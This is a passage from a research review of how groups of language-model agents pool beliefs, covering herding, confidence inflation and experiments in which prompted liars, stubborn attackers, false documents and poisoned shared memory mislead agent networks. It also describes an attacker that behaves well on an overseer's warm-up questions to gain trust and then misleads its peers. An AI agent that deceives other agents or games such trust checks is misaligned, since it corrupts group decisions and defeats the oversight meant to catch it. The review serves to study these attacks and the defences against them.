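Liu and colleagues conclude that attention width controls collective intelligence. The last row suggests a narrower conclusion for these small groups. Narrow attention lowered performance by 13 to 20 percentage points without a misleading hub, and the near-total collapse occurred only when the one message that agents received was also wrong. This matches the earlier case of a group that hears only a stubborn agent, and the classical theory predicts the same outcome when applied to the network of messages that agents actually receive.

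Larger groups can fail without any deception. In Werewolf games with 16 agents and narrow attention, the villagers were right only 16 percent of the time even when the werewolf made no false accusation. With wide attention, they were right 59 percent of the time, whether or not the werewolf made one. Narrow attention kept most of the alibis from reaching most of the players.

The recovery under wide attention is harder to explain as averaging. HiddenBench is designed so that the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, so an average of the agents' first choices would usually be wrong. The agents succeeded because their messages contained the clues. Log-linear pooling could also have worked in the refuge example, since one clue rules out Pine Retreat and another rules out Maple Lodge, but the agents would have needed to report probabilities for all three options instead of one choice.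 Prose can pass on evidence that a single answer leaves out, and the models of belief pooling don't include this advantage.

Receiving more messages didn't help every model. Without a misleading hub, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 55 percent with narrow attention to 33 percent with wide attention. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen models in the study are small by 2026 standards, so a frontier model might make better use of a long prompt.

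The remaining benchmark, AgentsNet, tests coordination instead of belief. Each agent must choose a different colour from its neighbours. In groups with two stronger agents, putting those agents in the most connected positions led to 1.5 fewer conflicts with 8 agents and 10.6 fewer with 50. The effects were weak elsewhere. Widening attention raised accuracy from 30 to 37 percent in a debate where all agents had the same information, and made no difference in a game about sharing a fishery.

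### Equalising influence

The equalised rows in the table use a protocol that limits the total weight any source receives. Each source has a divisor, initially 1. Each agent divides the weight it would give a source by that source's divisor, then rescales its weights to sum to one. After each round, the protocol multiplies each source's divisor by the total weight that source received. A total weight of 8 makes the divisor eight times as large, and a total weight of 0.5 halves it. The process settles when every source receives a total weight of exactly one.

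At that point the weights each agent receives sum to one, as do the weights it gives, so every agent has a centrality of 1/n and the effective sample size is n.

One price update per discussion round may be too slow. With 24 agents on HiddenBench and narrow attention, accuracy rose from 10 to 61 percent during the discussion. In Werewolf with 16 agents, it rose only from 5 to 18 percent, and it was no higher than 24 percent even with fully adjusted prices.

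In log-linear pooling, equalised weights would remove the advantage a misled agent gains from a central position. In the earlier star network of 100 agents, a misled coordinator would hold 1 percent of the centrality instead of 33.6 percent. However, the other 99 agents' weights on the coordinator could then total at most one, or about 1 percent each, so information would spread very slowly.

Equalising agents' influence also gives less weight to a well-informed central agent. Liu and colleagues give a version that assigns more influence to agents with more precise signals, but it requires knowing how precise the signals are. An operator who runs many agents would gain influence under either version, because each new agent gets a share.

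### Agents that see only decisions

In some systems, agents share only their decisions, which convey less than their beliefs would. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) studies agents that act one after another. Each reads a private text and announces a decision, such as whether a social media user spreads hate speech. Later agents see the decisions but not the texts. The language model only sorts each text into a category, while ordinary code applies Bayes' rule and chooses the decision.

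The paper proves that such agents *herd* in finite time with probability one, meaning that from some point on they all make the same decision whatever their own texts indicate. If an agent's reading of its text is right 80 percent of the time, a text that contradicts an answer divides the odds of that answer by four. Once earlier decisions have pushed the shared belief in one answer above 0.8, a contrary text can't bring it below 0.5. The agent then gives the same answer whatever its text indicates, so the next agent learns nothing from its decision and the shared belief stops changing.

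If the shared belief starts at 0.5 and an agent with evenly balanced evidence follows its own text, herding begins once one answer is two decisions ahead. The herd is then wrong with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 6 percent. Reading more texts does not correct the error, even though every agent is honest and reads its text correctly.

A prior belief can also leave the agents permanently wrong. In a simulation with six levels of hatefulness, an initial belief of 0.41 or more that a user was harmless led the agents to settle on "harmless" after a few texts, whatever the user had posted. Under the convergence theorems, agents recover from far worse priors because the beliefs they report still reflect each new signal. Jain and Krishnamurthy propose that agents share their private readings until the shared belief reaches a chosen threshold, which delays herding and makes an error less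 likely.

They also describe agents that update a shared belief without a fixed order. An agent's old evidence can then return to it inside the shared belief, and the agent counts it again. Theorem 6 of Molavi and colleagues shows that this error can make a group certain of a false state. Because code does all the updating, these results concern the system's design and would hold whichever language model read the texts.

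### Whether discussion inflates confidence

Averaging beliefs can't make any agent more confident than the most confident agent already was, at least when there are two states. If discussion alone makes language models more confident than any of them was at the start, they are doing something other than averaging.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models argued opposite sides of a question and repeatedly estimated their own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the estimates should average 50 percent. In debates between different models, they averaged 72.9 percent after the opening statements and 83.3 percent after the closing ones. When a model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance was 50 percent, the average still rose from 50 to 57.1 percent.

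Over-counting old evidence can't explain that last increase. Multiplying log-odds of zero leaves them at zero, so something else must have pushed each copy towards its own side. It may have been the debate format, which gives each model a side to defend. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how much confidence would grow among agents that cooperate.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) comes closer to cooperative pooling. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from the same list of symptoms. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw the question, its own previous answer and one neighbour's, and then reported new probabilities. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models. In many runs, belief in the right diagnosis rose above every agent's starting level.

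Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden *anchor*, an internal belief that keeps pulling an agent regardless of its neighbours. They tested the idea by fitting an anchor model to some runs and using it to predict the changes in others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model explained 44 percent of the variation in those changes, compared with about 5 percent for linear averaging. For Qwen3-32B it had no clear advantage, and for gpt-oss-20b it made the predictions much worse. They conclude that gpt-oss-20b essentially averages linearly, but averaging explained only about 13 percent of the variation in its changes.

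The study did not test log-linear pooling, but with three or more states that rule can also produce a belief higher than any agent's initial belief. For example, if one agent assigns three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, their equally weighted log-linear pool assigns 0.56 to the first state. This happens because each agent doubts a different alternative, and pooling combines their doubts. The agents may also have counted the symptoms more than once, because every prompt repeated them. The extra confidence often favoured the right diagnosis in this study, but the same process would strengthen a shared mistake.

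If discussion can distort confidence, a designer may prefer to collect the agents' answers separately and combine them with a formula. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from debate were unstable and came more from combining answers than from discussion.

### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in several ways at once:

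| | Firsova and colleagues | Yazici and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Jain and Krishnamurthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What agents send | probabilities | prose | prose and one answer | a decision |
| New evidence | a tag every round | none | none after the start | one text per agent |
| True answer | yes | no | yes, in the belief tasks | yes |
| Source of the weights | assumed equal in the prediction | stated in the prompt | set by software | Bayes' rule in code |
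| Outcome | close to log-linear pooling | right speed, wrong consensus | depends on which messages arrive | herding, sometimes on a false state |

The format of the messages is the most obvious explanation. A prompt that lists several probabilities and asks for a revised one nearly asks for an average. A prompt full of arguments about Bitcoin also brings up what the model learned about it in training. But numbers alone don't ensure averaging, since the Llama agents that diagnosed diseases exchanged numbers too. The model family may also matter. The gpt-oss-20b agents, which showed no sign of an anchor, run on a smaller relative of the model that Firsova and colleagues used.

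Fresh evidence may matter even more, because it can hide a bias. For example, a bias might pull the agents' log-odds 5 percent of the way towards even odds each round. If every tag adds 1 to the log-odds on average, this pull lowers the total after 15 rounds from 15 to about 10.7. Both totals correspond to beliefs above 0.9999, so the total variation distance would show no difference. If the evidence adds only 0.081 per round, the same pull stops the log-odds at about 1.6, a belief of 0.84, and the agents never become certain. The film experiments could therefore have matched the theory even if the agents had the kind of bias that dominated the discussions of Bitcoin.

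Stating numerical self-weights in the prompts brought agents closer together, but their consensus still didn't follow from their initial opinions. When Yazici and colleagues removed these weights, the final disagreement rose from 0.083 to 0.165. Even the generalised theorem of Oukaci and colleagues may not apply to these systems, because software that withholds messages can break the strong connection the theorem requires, and a constant pull towards a trained opinion is not a weight on any agent in the network.

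None of these studies switched the same agents between numbers and prose, or between fresh evidence and none, while keeping everything else the same. A more demanding version of the film experiment would make both switches, with weak evidence, several true films and many more rounds. It would also compare log-odds instead of probabilities, to test whether the agents' log-odds keep growing at the predicted rate or level off.

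## Experiments with false information in networks of language models

Several research teams have added persistently bad agents to groups of language models. In most of these experiments, the bad agent is prompted to lie or to never change its position. Experiments that corrupt only what an honest agent reads are harder to find, although the threshold for misled agents concerns that case.

### One stubborn agent

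In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) placed one attacker in each group of four, six or eight agents. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported a probability for each option after every round. Half of the 200 questions tested common sense and half tested choosing a software tool. The researchers prompted the attacker with a random wrong answer, presented as its own belief, and told it to keep defending that answer. They used six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

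They describe the discussions with a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It is linear pooling with a permanent pull towards each agent's first belief:

new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs].

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its first belief, and α is how much of its current belief it keeps when it hears others. Suppose an honest agent starts with a belief of 0.9 in the right answer and hears only an attacker that always reports zero. If γ is 0, the honest agent's belief eventually falls to zero. If γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, it settles at 0.30, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. This final belief is a weighted average, with a weight of one-third on the agent's first belief and two-thirds on its neighbour's report. Abedini and colleagues call the neighbour's weight the agent's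 *effective peer pull*.

We can calculate from their formulas how large the peer pull must be before the attacker accounts for more than half of the group's average opinion, which includes the attacker's own. The table shows the results for six agents that weight their neighbours equally. The last column shows how often honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one on questions they would all have got right without the attacker.

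| Attacker's position | Peer pull needed | Honest agents misled |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.40 | 65% |
| Anywhere, if everyone hears everyone | 0.77 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.87 | 24% |

The order of the three positions agrees with the theory. The fitted model explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' beliefs. When the researchers fitted it without the last three rounds, it still explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation in those rounds.

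This test is easier than the one in the study by Yazici and colleagues because Abedini and colleagues estimate the weights from the conversations themselves. Yazici and colleagues used weights stated in the prompts to predict each consensus, and simple averaging failed. Beliefs also usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing changes after round 7 might be nearly as accurate.

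Their proposed defence reduces the attacker's weight. An overseer who knows the answers to ten warm-up questions scores each agent on them and squares its accuracy to get a trust score, so 80 percent accuracy gives 0.64. The overseer then attaches the score to every message from that agent, and the other agents' prompts tell them to follow the most trusted peers instead of the majority. The table gives the share of honest agents misled, averaged over the three positions:

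| Defence and attacker | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Fixed trust scores | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Fixed scores, attacker behaves well in the warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Same attacker, overseer also checks a random fifth of later questions | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

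If an attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, the defence helps the attacker. Later checks reduce much of this harm, but for three of the five models the results are still worse than with no defence.

An honest agent could cause the same problem if its archive were wrong about only one subject. It would answer warm-up questions on other subjects correctly, earn a high score, and then pass on its error with that score attached.

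The researchers also tried making the honest agents more stubborn and persuasive, and adding more of them. Both generally helped, although an attacker at the centre of a star network kept much of its advantage. However, stubborn agents find it harder to reach a legitimate agreement.

### Advisers that lie

In many systems, one agent consults several others and then decides alone. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement. The deciding agent received the answers and reasons of five peers once, with no further discussion. Between zero and five of the peers had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered social bias, academic subjects and the use of software tools. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5.

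Most deciding agents withstood one or two liars among their five peers, but their accuracy collapsed when three lied. With five liars, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 percent. The reasoning model o4-mini showed the same pattern.

The prompts may explain part of this, because they told the deciding agent to integrate the perspectives of all agents and to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", without explaining its choice. An agent following these instructions will tend to side with the majority, so the experiment measures obedience to the prompt as well as conformity.

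The length of a liar's argument mattered as well as the number of liars. When a single liar's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 percentage points on the questions about social bias. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the questions whose text stated the answer, and almost none on those where the right answer was that nobody could know.

Lying agents generally did more harm when they ran on a more capable model, but it also mattered whether they came from the same model family as their targets. In several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled other Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion had no extra effect on Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered the 14B model's score by up to 7 points on some questions. In the pooling formulas, a neighbour's influence depends on its weight and its reported belief. In these experiments it also depended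 on how the neighbour argued, so an agent's centrality could change from one message to the next.

Three liars among five did much less damage in a test by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*. (This is a different group from the one that studied attention width.) Five agents first answered a question, then read one another's answers and reasons and revised their own, and an orchestrator made the final decision. The table shows how often liars made the group wrong on questions it answered correctly without them:

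| Model | Liars among five agents | Group made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3.3% |

The liars in the table all promoted the same wrong answer. When three liars on GPT-4o each chose their own wrong answer, the figure was 11.3 percent instead of 28.3 percent. In the configurations tested, at most 3.26 percent of the honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it, so the liars succeeded mainly by influencing the orchestrator's decision rather than by persuading honest agents.

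The honest agents in this experiment had worked out an answer before they heard any lies, and the orchestrator could compare the evidence behind each answer. These two differences from the experiment by Ko and colleagues probably helped, as did the newer models.

### Evidence that nobody else can check

Newer models offer less protection when a lie concerns something that only the liar claims to have seen. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each saw only some of the moves. To work out where the object ended up, they exchanged testimony and then held three rounds of public discussion. The researchers ran every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, once with only honest agents and once with a liar who had seen the last move.

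A majority of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5 percent of runs when everyone was honest, and in 14.2 percent when there was one liar. About half of the failures with a liar ended in a majority for the wrong place. The rest ended in no agreement or in a majority that could not tell which place was right. Grok-4.5 was the most accurate model without a liar and the least accurate with one.

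One of the five agents lied, and it was one of only two that had seen the last move, so it held half of the decisive evidence. In some of the stories, it invented a further move that the other witness could have missed. An agent that assumes all reports are honest has good reason to believe that move happened. The convergence theorems also assume honest reports, so their guarantees don't apply here.

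False testimony continued to mislead the group after the lying agent had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The other four agents reached the right majority in 93 of 120 stories when the witness left without testifying, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony once before leaving. The liar didn't have to be stubborn, because the honest agents repeated its claim.

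Repetition also made the lie harder to trace. In the runs where the liar stayed, agents that relied only on the false testimony in the last round had received it through an average of 2.66 steps, compared with 1.33 for those that relied only on the true testimony. An agent that hears the same claim from several colleagues may count it several times, as in the earlier examples of over-counting. Yan and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated reports.

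When three observers who had seen none of the moves joined the discussion, the number of majorities for the wrong place fell by 90 percent, but the number for the right place also fell somewhat. The observers made the group more cautious but did not help it find the right place.

### Honest agents that read false documents

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tests the agents that most closely match the misled agents of the theory. Some agents received a false passage about the question as extra information, but none were instructed to deceive. In each debate, three agents running on the same model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) discussed a question of common sense, moral judgment or fact for three to five rounds.

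A false passage lowered the accuracy of a single agent by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually made little difference. To measure the effect of debate, the researchers compared it with a majority vote among three copies that never communicated. The same number of copies had read the false passage in both cases.

When one of the three agents was misled, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral judgments it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misled agent sometimes persuaded others that would have outvoted it. When two or three agents were misled, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points. Debate helped even when all three had read the false passage, so the agents must have drawn on information already in the model. But debates among three misled agents were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read the passage.

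Misled agents were no more persuasive than other agents that disagreed with their colleagues, but they disagreed more often. Colleagues adopted the misled agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 percent of cases) than when it spoke first (0 to 17 percent). A pooling formula where all agents update at once does not capture this effect of speaking order.

Adding a sentence to the prompt warning that the information might be unreliable raised voting accuracy by up to 18 points after debates in which all three agents were misled. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote did not help. The debates used only passages that GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B had both judged misleading. These passages did more harm than average, so ordinary errors would probably cause smaller losses.

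False evidence can also reach every agent at once through a shared memory. Such memories often resolve contradictions by returning only one of the conflicting facts. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) planted false facts in a shared memory and compared this method with showing the agents all the conflicting facts in ranked order. Showing them all cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 of 122. A filter that favoured facts about things already in the memory failed because every planted fact named such a thing, while only 53 percent of the true answers did.

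*MADBench* also tested false documents, but these contained planted instructions as well as false claims, so the effect of the false claims alone is unclear.

### A hundred agents with different documents

In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) studied a much larger network of 100 agents running Llama-3.1-8B. At least 35 percent of the agents had a document with the right answer. The others received a random mix of correct, false, incomplete and empty documents. Most agents had few listeners, but a few had many. After ten rounds, each agent gave the right answer, a wrong one or "don't know".

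The share of right answers depended on how much the agents could tell one another:

| Message to neighbours | News events | Fiction | Facts that changed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 59% | 54% | 46% |
| Up to 50 tokens | 62% | 63% | 51% |
| Up to 100 tokens | 66% | 70% | 54% |

The results differed more in their spread than in their averages. For news events, the share of right answers had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points when agents sent only answers, close to the maximum of 49 possible with this average. This suggests that the network often ended with nearly everyone right or nearly everyone wrong. With 100 tokens, the standard deviation was only 5 points, and a typical network ended with 66 percent of agents right, 23 percent wrong and 11 percent undecided. Sending only answers thus seems to produce something like the herding described earlier, while explanations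 preserve some disagreement.

To explain when networks amplify errors, Jain and colleagues model agents that switch between truth and error, much as people catch an infection and recover from it. If 30 percent of wrong agents become right in each round and 10 percent of right agents become wrong, the share of right agents settles at

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75 percent.

Both rates depend on how many of an agent's neighbours are right. If this dependence is weak, the network settles at the same share of right agents from any starting point, so an early error fades. If it is strong, the network can settle at different shares depending on where it starts, and an early majority of wrong agents can persist. In a test with 100 agents on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the researchers fitted such a model to the first 150 interactions. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the actual share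 of right agents.

The effect of the correct documents depended on which agents had them, as the centrality-weighted sum predicts. More agents ended up right when the most influential ones had these documents, while giving them to agents with little influence barely changed the outcome. Placing stronger models in the influential positions also helped.

Adding agents did not reliably improve accuracy. On questions about facts that had changed after the model's training, a smaller share of agents answered correctly in larger networks. All the agents had learned the same outdated facts, so each new agent added the same bias.

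Group size can strengthen a bias even when neither answer is true or false. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that meet in random pairs, remember their last five meetings, and earn points when both choose the same one of two words. GPT-4o agents began with no preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs, groups of ten in 72 percent, groups of 100 in 98 percent, and groups of 1,000 in all runs.

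Small groups could settle on either word by chance, but chance stopped affecting the outcome in larger groups. The earlier table shows a similar effect from pooling separate documents from a poisoned archive. But averaging beliefs can't create a preference that no agent or document contributed, whereas interaction did so in this game. It also reversed a preference for one pair of words, where individual Llama agents favoured one word and groups of six or more favoured the other. The game rewards agreement instead of truth, so it supports only an analogy with shared errors about facts. Still, a developer who tests only one or ten agents may miss a bias that appears in a group of a thousand.

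### Comparison with the predicted threshold

According to the theory, a network adopts the misled agents' belief when their evidence, weighted by centrality, exceeds that of the honest agents. These experiments did not measure average evidence, so they allow only a rough comparison with the theory.

If all agents are equally influential and equally persuasive, the theory predicts a tipping point of one half. Ko and colleagues found a collapse between two and three liars out of five, which fits this prediction. But a simple majority vote would have the same tipping point, so the result doesn't show that the agents pooled beliefs. Cases where agents hold unequal evidence are more informative. In the stories by Yan and colleagues, a fifth of the agents was enough to tip the group when they held half of the decisive evidence, which is at least the direction the theory predicts.

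Becker and colleagues found no sudden switch. On the common-sense questions, one misled agent out of three caused 25 to 28 percent of the loss that three caused. This doesn't contradict a sharp threshold, because accuracy is an average over many questions. Suppose an honest agent's knowledge gives the right answer log-odds of k, and a false passage leaves a misled agent at −2. With one misled agent in three, equal log-linear pooling gives

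(2k − 2)/3,

which is negative only if k is below 1. If k varies evenly from 0 to 3 across questions, one misled agent defeats the group on a third of them. Two misled agents defeat it on all of them. Every question has a sharp tipping point, but the overall accuracy falls in steps.

The agents often didn't converge, which disagrees more clearly with the theory. In five-agent debates by Becker and colleagues, only 10 to 36 percent of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Honest majorities mostly won by outvoting the misled agents, whereas in the theorems the honest agents eventually convince the misled ones. The debates lasted only a few rounds, which may be too few to test a result about the long run. The misled agents also kept the false passage in their prompts throughout, which may have acted like the permanent attachment in the Friedkin–Johnsen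 model.

None of these experiments combined a steady supply of honest evidence with a few persistently misled agents, the situation for which the threshold was derived. The film experiment by Firsova and colleagues could do so by giving some agents mostly tags from the wrong film. They already measure how the model reads each tag, so they could calculate the threshold in advance.

All of these results come from controlled tests. If a false belief spread among deployed agents, investigators could use the message logs to see which agents repeated it and in what order, but could rarely tell from them whether the agents had persuaded one another or had separately read the same false page. To find out, they would need a record of what each agent had read, and would have to rerun the agents on the same documents without letting them communicate.
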